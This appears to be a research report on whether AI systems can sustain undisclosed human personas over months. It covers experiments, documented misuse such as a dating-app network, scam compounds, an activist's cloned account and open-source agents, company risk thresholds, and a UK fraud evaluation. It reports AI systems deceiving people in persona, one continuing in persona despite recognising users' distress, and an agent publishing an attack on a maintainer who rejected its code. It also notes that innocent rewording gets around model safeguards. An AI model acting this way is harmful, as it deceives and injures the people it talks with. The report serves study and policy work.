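| Zurich experiment, AI | Four months | Almost none, with about one comment per thread | A researcher approved every comment | No | A user raising concerns about AI; removals by Reddit did not count |
| Cicero, AI | Eight weeks | About three anonymous games per opponent | Cicero chose its own moves and messages | Players weren't told that Cicero was an AI | A player saying that an account was a bot |
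| *LLMs Among Us*, AI | Three rounds of four days | Repeated, within a round | Researchers designed the personas | Yes, but not about which accounts | A participant's label after the round |
| Robin Sage, human | 28 days | Varied from one accepted request to repeated messages | A person did everything | No | No fixed rule; some contacts checked and saw through her |
| NATO exercise, human | About four weeks | Some, through groups and friend requests | People did everything | The soldiers were not | Not the main measure; the team counted soldiers identified and actions obtained |

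Cicero worked independently and the Zurich experiment ran for four months, but combining these rows doesn't show that a system could work alone for four months, because each exercise avoided a difficulty that another faced. Cicero held real conversations without having to keep an invented life consistent. The Zurich accounts did invent lives, but they rarely had to discuss them more than once.

Even the successes are hard to compare because they were judged by different rules, as the last column shows. The Zurich rule counted only concerns that users raised, so Robin Sage could have passed it for as long as the people who doubted her kept their conclusions to themselves. Most of the Zurich accounts would have failed if removal by the platform had counted as detection.

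## What real operations show, and how much of the work people still do

Because fraudsters and propagandists don't seek ethics approval, they have run undisclosed AI personas on a larger scale than any researcher has attempted. The largest documented case is a network of more than 20 dating apps, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists as GTG-15001. A studio in China advertised the apps as fully human, while Claude wrote the messages for most of the profiles.

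### The dating-app network

Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person, or fewer than seven a day. Joanne Pruitt, the invented bookkeeper who sends Walt 20 messages a day, would pass 94 on her fifth day.

The average per relationship was probably lower still, because people on dating apps usually match with several profiles. If each user talked to five personas, the average would be about 19 messages per pair. The average can also hide a few very long conversations. The total would be the same if 24,000 people accounted for 50 messages each and another 1,000 for 1,160 each. In that case, only the 1,000 would have had anything like a relationship. Anthropic hasn't published the distribution or said how long any pair kept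 talking.

Matching this volume would take about 280 people, each sending one message a minute for ten hours a day.

About a quarter of the profiles in a user's feed in the network belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They made the apps seem authentic by appearing live on video and following users from real accounts, which Claude could not do. When they chatted, they chose among replies suggested by another provider's small model. Choosing one prevented any automatic reply from Claude, so Claude may also have answered for workers who were slow to respond.

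The AI personas had no worker behind them. Claude's instructions were never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for calls or photos, and to follow a fixed sequence of conversational stages. When no real person was available, the software faked likes and profile visits, and used recordings to fake video. The paid workers therefore seem to have made the apps as a whole more credible, rather than stepping in for individual AI personas. A user who had just seen one match live on video had less reason to doubt the next.

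Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single chat revealed the deception or the charges. In a few cases, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in persona.

The studio's software also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. No published experiment, including the seven-day trust study and the Zurich experiment, has a comparable running record. If the studio had the date of each suspicion and the number of users still chatting, it could have estimated a weekly hazard of suspicion from thousands of relationships. Some suspicious users may have kept chatting, so suspicion isn't the same as exposure. Anthropic has published no figures from this record.

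The studio owned the platform, an advantage few operators share. Its own staff had created the fake accounts, whereas the staff of Joanne's forum might investigate hers. Apple's and Google's app stores reviewed the apps, but the studio hid the incriminating features during review. The network is therefore good evidence that AI personas can hold short romantic chats in bulk, but it provides little evidence about whether they could survive on a platform whose operators look for them.

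### Inside the scam compounds

Romance-baiting scams need much longer relationships. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports interviews, conducted between 2022 and 2025, with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, made up 115 of them, and the other 30 held roles such as team leader, compound manager or money launderer.

The researchers conclude that 87% of the labour goes into finding victims and building trust with them, mostly by following scripts in text chats. The figure comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, so other compounds may differ. About 260 of them chatted with victims, and about 40 handled management, technology, money laundering and the final step of taking victims' money. Senior staff take over for that step once a victim trusts the persona. Insiders described it as too critical to automate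 because it requires improvisation and one error can waste weeks of work.

The 87% is a share of staff. It indicates how much of the work is conversation, but not whether a model could do all of it equally well.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages, had the model draft or translate a reply, and copied the result into the chat. Fewer than 35% described newer practices, such as trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models.

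That comparison is at least a year old. By April 2026 the dating-app studio evidently found automated conversation worthwhile, but its finances were different because its users paid to keep chatting and it had to pay its workers.

According to the interviews, scammers also lower their chance of being exposed by dropping people who keep expressing doubts, reply rarely or have little money, mostly in the early stages. The relationships that last for months are therefore with people they chose partly for trusting easily. A test that uses ordinary volunteers and doesn't let the persona drop anyone is harder than what scammers face. An AI system could still be useful to a scammer even if half its contacts exposed it in the first week, because the scammer would have spent little time on them.

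### Political personas and a cloned activist

Influence operations tend to create many personas that rarely converse. Anthropic describes nine such operations. One, which Anthropic traced to an advertising agency in France, ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Another managed roughly 1,000 fake accounts for a campaign aimed at Malaysian voters.

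Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The company rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (content that stays in a single community on one platform) to Six. Its highest rating was a Four, for an operation that broadcast through a radio station in the Central African Republic and so didn't depend on fake accounts to reach listeners.

Low engagement doesn't mean that readers recognised the personas as fake, since people ignore most posts by strangers, whoever wrote them, and Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience. Anthropic can see what operators produce with Claude, but not what happens after they publish it. These cases therefore mostly provide evidence about failure to attract readers rather than failure to pass as human.

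In GTG-84006, people whom Anthropic links to an Iranian opposition group had a shared AI agent clone a real activist's Telegram account. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts had no idea that AI was involved. The network also analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and compiled profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

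The activist's contacts knew the person being imitated, as did the judges in Shi and colleagues' experiment, but unlike the judges, they had no warning that they might be talking to an AI. Anthropic gives neither the length of the conversations nor the number of contacts who became suspicious. The case shows that operators have tried to imitate a real person in live chats, but not how well the imitation held up.

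In GTG-14010, an operation that Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, a Chinese-speaking operator who knew no Arabic tried to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. Over several days of outreach, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies in real time and checked whether the wording suited the target. The operator directed the whole operation, but Claude's help made a large difference because the operator couldn't have written the messages alone.

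### Remote workers who keep their jobs

North Korean remote workers run some of the most durable personas themselves. They take jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities and send their pay to the North Korean government. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how one group, which the company calls Jasper Sleet, uses AI to get and keep these jobs. The workers use it to translate colleagues' messages, draft professional replies, answer technical questions, write code, and keep a consistent tone across email, chat and documents.

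Microsoft gives no typical length of employment, but a few investigations offer some indication. In *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, the security company Huntress describes several incidents it investigated at organisations it works with. According to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026), a news report on those investigations, Huntress had six months of audit logs for three employees who presented themselves as Chinese nationals. If all three were active throughout, they kept up their personas with the same employer for about half a year.

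The published clues came from records rather than conversations. Fewer than half of each account's actions fell within expected business hours, and activity peaked at midnight UTC, or 9 a.m. in Pyongyang. Two employees at one company had submitted photos of identity cards with identical damage on the back, because both photos showed the same card. These clues would have been just as visible if an AI had written every message.

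A single persona may also need several people. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a newcomer's first three weeks in one cell, based on access McKenzie gained to its Slack workspaces. The newcomer had no technical skills. The cell had recruited her for her spoken English, to work as a "caller" who attends interviews and client meetings while others do the technical work. Within days she had a persona and an interview with a client's chief executive.

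Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a cell that used AI in interviews and relied on a laptop farm, where a helper keeps employers' laptops online so that the workers appear to be in the United States. The right human baseline for an AI system that holds a job for months may therefore be a team in which different people talk, write code and look after the equipment.

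### Contributors to open-source software

People who maintain open-source software often know each other only through code and written comments, so an agent can build a reputation among them without appearing on camera.

In May 2026 a developer of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, found what appeared to be an AI agent working through a contributor's account. LWN.net's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* describes an agent that reassigned bugs, posted unhelpful replies and persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Fedora's installer. It also proposed changes to several other projects, some of which accepted them. The account has since lost its group privileges.

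The earliest suspicious action was on 7 April, 50 days before the developer raised the problem publicly on 27 May, though regular activity began only in mid-May. One team had taken the agent for an eager new contributor whose replies were slightly odd but always plausible. Erratic work prompted the investigation. The account's owner said someone had stolen the login details, and the developer couldn't find out who had been running the agent. The developer found nothing outright malicious, but another maintainer pointed out that an attacker slowly gaining trust might look very similar.

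MJ Rathbun, another coding agent, identified itself as an AI, so it doesn't count as impersonation, but its operator later said it received little supervision. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected its code, the agent published an article attacking him. Shambaugh's analysis appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, respond to comments and keep a blog, and described their own part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision".

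The agent read files describing its character at the start of each session, and it could edit them. The operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines in the files had appeared. Persona descriptions stayed fixed in the 100-round drift experiments, but an agent that rewrites its own description can drift even while following it perfectly.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had only pretended to be an AI. He had a lot of evidence, including a 59-hour stretch of activity and differences in style between the agent's and the operator's posts, even in the shape of their apostrophes. He still couldn't rule out closer human control, so an observer with only a chat history has little hope of measuring an agent's independence.

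### Degrees of independence

The table sorts the cases by what people still do once a conversation is under way. It includes the Zurich experiment and the seven-day study for comparison.

| Degree | What people do | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, person sends | Direct the conversation and use AI for wording, translation or advice | Scam compounds; North Korean remote workers; the recruiter in GTG-14010 |
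| AI writes, person approves | Choose or check each message | Paid workers on the dating apps; the Zurich experiment |
| AI converses, person steps in | Take over for events such as calls, doubts or requests for money | No clear case, though a scam with automated trust-building and a human finish would fit |
| AI runs the persona, people supervise | Set the goal, design the persona and look at results | AI personas on the dating apps; the agent in the seven-day study; MJ Rathbun, by its operator's account |
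| No person involved | Nothing, including the choice of goal | None documented |

Two cases are hard to classify by autonomy. The cloned activist's agent could work without someone directing each session, but the network had a committee that approved material, and it is unclear whether its approval covered the live chats. How autonomous the Fedora agent was depends on who was running it.

None of these cases documents an AI system that kept one undisclosed relationship going for months by itself. Scammers and remote workers keep personas going for weeks or months, but a person sends the messages. The dating-app personas chatted with users without a person sending the messages, but they averaged at most 94 messages per user.

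An operation can be high-risk even when the AI has little autonomy. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate, and notes that people directed every step in several of its most serious cyber cases. Autonomy mainly affects how much human work each additional victim requires, which is why it matters so much for scale.

### What text alone does not supply

Live video usually requires someone in front of a camera. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* cites insiders who said that compounds routinely use face-swapping software for short verification calls. Microsoft has seen Jasper Sleet use voice changers in interviews. In both cases the software disguises a real person on the call. The dating apps' fake video was recorded, so it didn't need anyone live, but it couldn't be used to answer unexpected questions.

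Identity documents are easier to fake as images than in person. Jasper Sleet used a face-swapping app to put its workers' faces into stolen documents, and scam compounds pay about $70 to $100 for the IDs behind their profiles. But some employers also require fingerprints or a drug test. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that the workers pay Americans to provide these, appear on camera, attend meetings, ship packages and keep work laptops connected at home. The FBI sees the growing use of these helpers as a reaction to better detection. Stricter checks may therefore lead operators to hire more people, which raises their costs but doesn't necessarily stop them.

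Payments need infrastructure outside the chat. The dating apps sold coins and could redirect purchases to outside payment companies. Scammers use fake investment sites, which one former worker said cost little more than $200. They also have specialists who launder the proceeds.

A persona that needs none of these things can manage without human help. Joanne could explain jammed bobbins by text for a year, but if she wanted a job, a loan or coffee with Carol, the operator would need a person's help or a good excuse. A text-only test is therefore most informative about purposes that text alone can achieve. For other purposes, testers need to record how often contacts ask for something beyond text and whether the relationship continues after the persona refuses.

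### What the caught operations leave out

Every operation described here was discovered, and undetected ones may differ. Careless operators are probably easier to catch, so the known cases may understate what careful operators can do. But Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for publication, which makes typical misuse look more advanced than it is. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

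A model provider also sees only part of what operators do with AI. One surveillance system in Anthropic's report ran on local models, so banning the developer's account did not shut it down. The operator of the MJ Rathbun agent switched between providers so that no single company would see everything the agent did. An impersonator could do the same. Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of another lab copying a model's abilities, so these operations don't show what similar operators could do with the strongest systems.

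The scam interviews have a different bias. The researchers found insiders through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and spoke only to people who were safe. These people can describe daily routines well, but none had reason to count how many victims became suspicious each week.

Few of the published accounts describe contacts exposing a persona. Anthropic found most of its influence operations through internal investigations, and employers or security companies caught the remote workers. The cases are therefore of little use for estimating the hazard from someone like Walt. When Anthropic banned the dating-app accounts, it may also have ended relationships that would otherwise have continued, and a survival analysis would treat those as censored.

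Even measuring the conversations under way on one day would give a misleading answer about how long relationships last. Suppose an app starts 100 relationships a week, of which 90 last one week and ten last 26 weeks. After the first 26 weeks, about 350 relationships are under way at any time, and 260 of them (74%) are 26-week relationships. An investigator who looked at that day's chats would conclude that most relationships last for months, although only one in ten does.

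Only two of these cases include dates that suggest how long a persona lasted. The employees Huntress investigated may have kept their personas for six months, but people ran those personas. The Fedora agent worked through its account for up to 50 days, with an unknown amount of human help. Providers could supply much of the missing data from records they already hold. For each pair of persona and contact, they could count the weeks between the first and last message and note whether the contact ever voiced suspicion, then publish the totals without releasing any messages.

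## Risk thresholds: when the capability would call for action

A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or harm at which a developer or authority commits to act. The action may be more tests, stronger safeguards or a decision not to release a model. Developers have set their most detailed thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The closest match for sustained impersonation is a scam outcome that Meta wrote into its safety framework in 2025, but Meta gave no figure for when a model would reach it.

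### Capability, outcome and uplift

A capability threshold describes what a system can do, whoever uses it. For example, a system might cross it if 80% of a persona's contacts had not realized it was an AI after 12 weeks. Testers can check this directly, but a harmless hobbyist persona would meet the threshold as easily as a scammer's.

An outcome threshold describes a harm, such as $1 billion lost to AI-run scams. A developer can't observe that harm before release, so it has to argue from threat scenarios, which are accounts of how the harm could happen.

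An uplift threshold describes how much more someone can do with the system than with the means they already have. If the system let one person run as many relationships as 20 workers can, the uplift would be large. The size of the uplift depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares misuse with a world that has no generative AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines an uplift study as one whose comparison group can use existing AI models.

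For scams, the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline could decide the result. All 34 scam insiders whom researchers asked about AI already used ChatGPT every day, so a new model might add little to what they have. Suppose each of five successive models lets a worker run 40% more relationships than the one before. Together they raise the number more than fivefold, which an evaluation would miss if it compared each model only with its predecessor instead of a fixed baseline.

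### Meta's scam outcome

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) listed "widespread economic damage" through "scaled long form fraud and scams" as one of three catastrophic cyber outcomes. In its threat scenario, an AI system automates a whole scam, such as pig butchering (also called romance-baiting). The system would groom victims, evade attempts to shut down its infrastructure, coordinate across platforms and move the money, all for much less than the same services cost on the black market.

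Meta included only outcomes that met four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least part of it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm is large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using existing tools.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

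The April 2026 version, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, keeps the scam outcome but changes the tiers.

| Tier | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario: release | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate |
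| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk: continue only with sufficient safeguards |

In 2025, Meta's "uniquely enable" test required that the scenario would not happen without the model. A model capable of running scams could hardly meet that test while competitors sold similar ones. The current test, "substantially contribute", only requires the model to be a material factor, so a model can reach the upper tiers more easily. The consequences of reaching them are now milder, because Meta may proceed at every tier if its safeguards are good enough.

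The scenario is also broader. It now names impersonation as an example and covers automation of victim targeting, messaging, personality generation, grooming "and/or" moving funds. A scam in which AI builds the trust and a person takes the money could fit the new wording, but not the 2025 wording, which required end-to-end automation. The cost comparison has also changed, from black-market prices to what is feasible without frontier AI.

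Meta is much less specific about how it would test for this. For its other two cyber outcomes, it starts with simple hacking challenges. A model that solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, given ten attempts at each challenge, stays in the moderate tier. For scams, experts look for the biggest bottlenecks in current operations, and Meta then designs a test and a threshold for each, but the framework does not list the bottlenecks or the thresholds.

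Meta's two examples of relevant abilities are laundering money with little human help and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts. A model could do both without ever keeping one person's trust for a month. Conversation would be an obvious bottleneck to add, since it occupied 87% of the staff in the compound division that *Love, Lies, and Language Models* examined. Meta has promised a preparedness report with each major release, including test results and, where available, comparisons with human experts. Results on long scam conversations would belong in that report.

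### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the EU code

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk category, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of company frameworks (2025) lists the categories OpenAI still tracks as biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

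OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026 in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) calls a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach. The newer framework includes "harmful manipulation", with influence operations and election interference as examples. A romance scam would fit only loosely. OpenAI sets three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation risks better than testing models beforehand. OpenAI could therefore apparently release a model without testing it for manipulation and still comply with the Frontier Governance Framework.

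Google DeepMind does set a level, which it also labels exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model", reasonably resulting in severe harm. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described an experiment related to this level. Researchers randomly assigned participants to material without AI, an AI model explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI model without such instructions. They measured participants' attitudes before and after, and then their behaviour. The experiment tests whether an AI system can change someone's mind, which it could do while openly being an AI, rather than how long someone believes in a persona.

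The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. The misalignment threshold includes deception, but the concern is a model that deceives its own users against its developer's wishes, which is a different problem from an operator instructing a model to deceive other people. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which does cover harmful manipulation and has tiers for assessing it.

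| Document | Closest risk | Duration | Hidden AI identity | Exposure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Large-scale scams | "Long form", with no length | Impersonation, and accounts that get past verification | None |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Harmful manipulation | Several interactions, with no length | Not mentioned | None |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Harmful manipulation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
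| Anthropic's scaling policy, July 2026 | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act by following the safety and security chapter of its code of practice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI's governance framework is also its public summary of how it complies with the code. The framework has no tiers for manipulation, so OpenAI reads the code as allowing it to leave the risk threshold for manipulation undefined.

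OpenAI and Anthropic each cover manipulation in the document they wrote for regulators but not in the policy that expresses their own priorities. This suggests that they included it because the law required it. If so, a regulator's definition may matter more for sustained impersonation than another voluntary commitment.

### The UK fraud study

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most systematic attempt to measure how far AI helps fraudsters. The team tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two prompts for each stage with advice from law enforcement. They worded the same requests in both openly criminal and innocent-sounding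 ways, such as research for a security talk. They also varied the criminal's skills and tried simple jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards. This produced 1,674 sequences of 12 prompts, or 20,088 evaluations.

GPT-4.1 graded every reply from 1 to 6 for actionability, meaning how directly a criminal could use it.

| Score | What the reply provides | Share of replies |
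|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A refusal or generic information | 88.5% |
| 3 | A tailored draft that needs more work | 5.9% |
| 4 to 6 | Material ready to use, or a tool that carries out tasks | 5.6% |

On a separate information scale, 67.5% of replies gave no more than a basic web search would. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models provide relatively little uplift for fraud unless someone works hard to get around their safeguards.

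These scores mostly reflect the models' willingness to comply. With innocent wording, the highest average for actionability (3.26) came from a Llama model with only eight billion parameters, whose safeguards had been removed by further training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, averaged 1.45. Innocent wording raised the average score by 0.86 points, while the simple jailbreaks made almost no difference.

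The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, attributes almost all the high-scoring replies to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures don't seem to support this if it refers only to the two "uncensored" models. These were two of about 30 model configurations, and 22.5% of their replies scored 4 or more. If every configuration received the same prompts, the two models produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use material, and ordinary models produced the rest at a much lower rate per reply. The summary may also be counting Mistral's ordinary open-weight models.

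The study has other limits, most of which Mai and colleagues acknowledge. They had no group of people using a search engine, so the web-search baseline is based on experts' judgement. They used fixed prompts, whereas a real criminal would adapt to each reply. The newest models date from 2025, and skilled attackers would probably get more out of them than simple jailbreaks did. The result therefore measures what a casual criminal could have obtained from those models, and is a poor guide to the most that AI could contribute.

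### Why the two studies don't conflict

The seven-day study found that people trusted a hidden AI partner more than a human one and were more likely to install an app for it. This is compatible with the UK study's finding of "relatively little uplift" because the two studies gave the AI different jobs. The UK study, by Mai and colleagues, included no victims and measured how much a model helps a criminal, who must then carry out the scam. In the seven-day study, the AI held the conversations itself.

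Safeguards also have little to detect when an operator tells a model to play a friendly 33-year-old consultant who cares about someone's day, whereas an open request for help with a romance scam gives the model a reason to refuse. The harm comes from the recipient's false belief and from what the operator later does with it, and neither needs to appear in the messages. This is probably why the content filters tested in the same research project missed its romance-baiting dialogues.

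The two kinds of help also matter to different people. A compound that already has scripts and trainers gains little from a model's advice, but it employs hundreds of people to chat. Advice may help a lone beginner more. A model could score 1 on every prompt in the UK study and still replace most of a compound's staff, because a model that refuses to explain a scam may still agree to play the consultant.

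An uplift study of the conversation itself would have to measure how much labour AI saves. Researchers could give two teams the same budget, only one of them with AI, and count how many relationships each team was still maintaining after three months. Nobody has published such a comparison.

### Does sustained impersonation need its own threshold?

One argument for a dedicated threshold is that sustained impersonation falls between existing categories. Persuasion tests measure changed opinions, cyber tests measure hacking, and autonomy tests measure how well a system completes tasks. A system could get better at keeping people's trust for months without a clear change in any of these. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects to OpenAI removing persuasion even from the list of risks it only researches, and more generally rejects defending only against dangers that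 someone can describe in detail.

Another reason to agree on a threshold in advance is that testing takes a long time. A test of a three-month impersonation takes at least three months, and developers often replace a model within that time. If they wait for clear evidence of harm before designing the test, people may have stopped using the model by the time the results are ready. With an agreed threshold, developers would at least know when to start.

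Opponents can answer that the harm is too spread out for a framework meant for catastrophes. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Romance fraud costs people in the UK about £106 million a year, according to a police figure that Mai and colleagues cite, but each case is a separate incident. Google DeepMind also argues that manipulation causes harm more slowly, which gives society time to build defences.

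Small losses can add up, however. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* estimates that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency was laundered through scam-linked accounts in four years. If one operator's software deceives 100,000 people, treating this as 100,000 unrelated incidents hides the common cause. Slowness is a better argument for lighter measures than for having no threshold, and in practice it hasn't led to lighter ones. Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security for its manipulation threshold as for its first cyber and weapons thresholds.

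The objection is stronger when the impersonation has a purpose other than theft. If Joanne Pruitt, the invented bookkeeper, becomes a moderator of her sewing forum, the members can remove her. That outcome is neither catastrophic nor irremediable, so it would rightly fail Meta's criteria.

Another objection is that **people already do this**, since scam compounds keep up false relationships for months and AI would only change who types. But Meta's criterion of novelty covers scale, cost and the kind of actor as well as the act itself. A compound needs buildings, guards and a supply of trafficked workers, which limits who can run one and gives the police somewhere to raid. An operation without chat workers could be much smaller and could move in a day. It might also reduce the demand for trafficked labour, which would be a benefit even if the number of fraud victims rose. The objection holds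 only if AI would leave both the amount of fraud and the range of people able to commit it roughly unchanged.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring points to a third objection, that **platforms and providers are better placed to act** after release. They can see accounts, payments and complaints, while a developer testing a model sees only what it might do. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI may now see persuasion partly as a matter for society and regulators. There is good evidence for monitoring, since Anthropic used it to find the dating-app network GTG-15001, though by then the apps had reached at least 25,000 people.

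A threshold could also help cover gaps in monitoring. Scammers move promising victims to encrypted apps, where platforms can't read the messages. The studio behind GTG-15001 owned its platform, so no outside platform operator could monitor it. A developer that releases a model's weights can't monitor what people do with their copies, so it last has full control when it decides whether to release them.

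Perhaps the most awkward objection is that models may already have crossed the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won people's trust for a week in an experiment published in 2025, and operators now have stronger models, some of them with open weights. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a release counts as adding little risk when similar models with few safeguards are already available. A threshold of one week would therefore change little. Models might not yet have crossed a threshold of several months, because nobody has tested any model for that long. Crossing it could also trigger measures other than holding a model back, such as warning platforms or more closely monitoring accounts that run many personas.

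On balance, the evidence supports adding a measurable level within existing categories, such as Meta's scam outcome or Google DeepMind's manipulation level, but not a new top-level category beside biological weapons. The companies' documents currently describe the harm but give developers no way to tell how close a model is to causing it.

### A worked threshold based on cost

Both versions of Meta's scam scenario refer to "significantly less" cost, so one way to make it measurable is to compare the cost of keeping up a relationship with AI and with a human worker. The unit here is a relationship that lasts 12 weeks. **Every figure in this table is an assumption, chosen to show the method.**

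| Assumed figure | Human worker | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | $150 a week per worker | $600 a week per supervisor |
| Relationships per worker or supervisor | 15 | 300 |
| Replies per relationship each week | 140 | 140 |
| Text the model reads for each reply | – | 20,000 tokens, at $1 per million |
| Text the model writes for each reply | – | 50 tokens, at $5 per million |
| Cost of finding each contact | $5 | $5 |
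| Chance of losing the contact to suspicion each week | 2% | 5% |

The human worker costs $10 per relationship-week ($150 ÷ 15). The AI system costs $4.84, of which $2.84 pays for the model and $2 for the supervisor.

Comparing these weekly costs would flatter the AI system, because the operator also pays for relationships that end early. The cost of each lasting relationship is therefore:

(cost of finding a contact + weekly cost × average weeks paid for) ÷ share of relationships that last 12 weeks

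If the human worker loses 2% of relationships each week, they run for 10.8 of the 12 weeks on average and 78% last to the end. Each lasting relationship costs about $144. If the AI system loses 5% each week, its relationships run for 9.2 weeks on average and 54% last to the end. Each lasting one costs about $92, which is 64% of the worker's cost.

Suppose a developer sets two levels, which are also assumptions. If the AI system costs less than the human worker, the developer runs larger tests and warns platforms. If it costs a fifth as much or less, the developer adds safeguards before release. The example reaches the lower level but not the higher one. Changing one or two assumptions at a time gives very different results:

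| Change to the example | AI system | Human worker | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $92 | $144 | 64% |
| No contact becomes suspicious of the AI | $63 | $144 | 44% |
| The AI loses 12.7% of contacts each week | $182 | $144 | 127% |
| Model prices fall by 90% | $48 | $144 | 34% |
| The same, with 3,000 relationships per supervisor | $17 | $144 | 12% |
| The human worker costs $600 a week | $92 | $555 | 16% |

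Cheaper models alone don't move the example to the higher level. Once model prices fall by 90%, the supervisor accounts for most of the weekly cost, so further savings depend on how independently the system works. A system that needs constant human help may do well in a test and still be too expensive to use widely.

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on which worker the AI is compared with. The same AI system costs well over a fifth as much as trafficked labour, but less than a fifth as much as someone on an ordinary wage. Trafficked labour may still be cheaper for compounds, as insiders reported, but that comparison is irrelevant to people who don't run a compound, and they are the ones who would gain something new from AI. Evaluators should therefore base a threshold on the costs of an operator who has to pay wages, or report both comparisons.

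The weekly hazard, the rate at which contacts become suspicious, is the hardest figure to estimate. Even if nobody exposed the AI in the seven-day study, its result only narrows the hazard to between zero and 12.7%. Across that range, with everything else as in the original example, the AI system's cost goes from less than half the worker's to about a quarter more. A developer can look up prices and count supervisors, but measuring the hazard in week nine requires a test that runs at least that long.

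## How to run a test that lasts months

A test that lasts months would need few new methods. The three-stage design described here combines methods from separate studies, and nobody has run it as a whole.

| Stage | Who meets the persona | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Scripted or AI contacts, over a few days | Contradictions, forgotten facts, leaks between contacts, persona drift | Whether a person would notice |
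| Panel | Consenting adults who know that some partners may be AI, over 12 real weeks | How often contacts expose the persona, and how far they trust it | The hazard among people with no warning |
| Audit | Investigators with the full account history | Whether the history contains enough evidence to identify an AI | Whether anyone would look |

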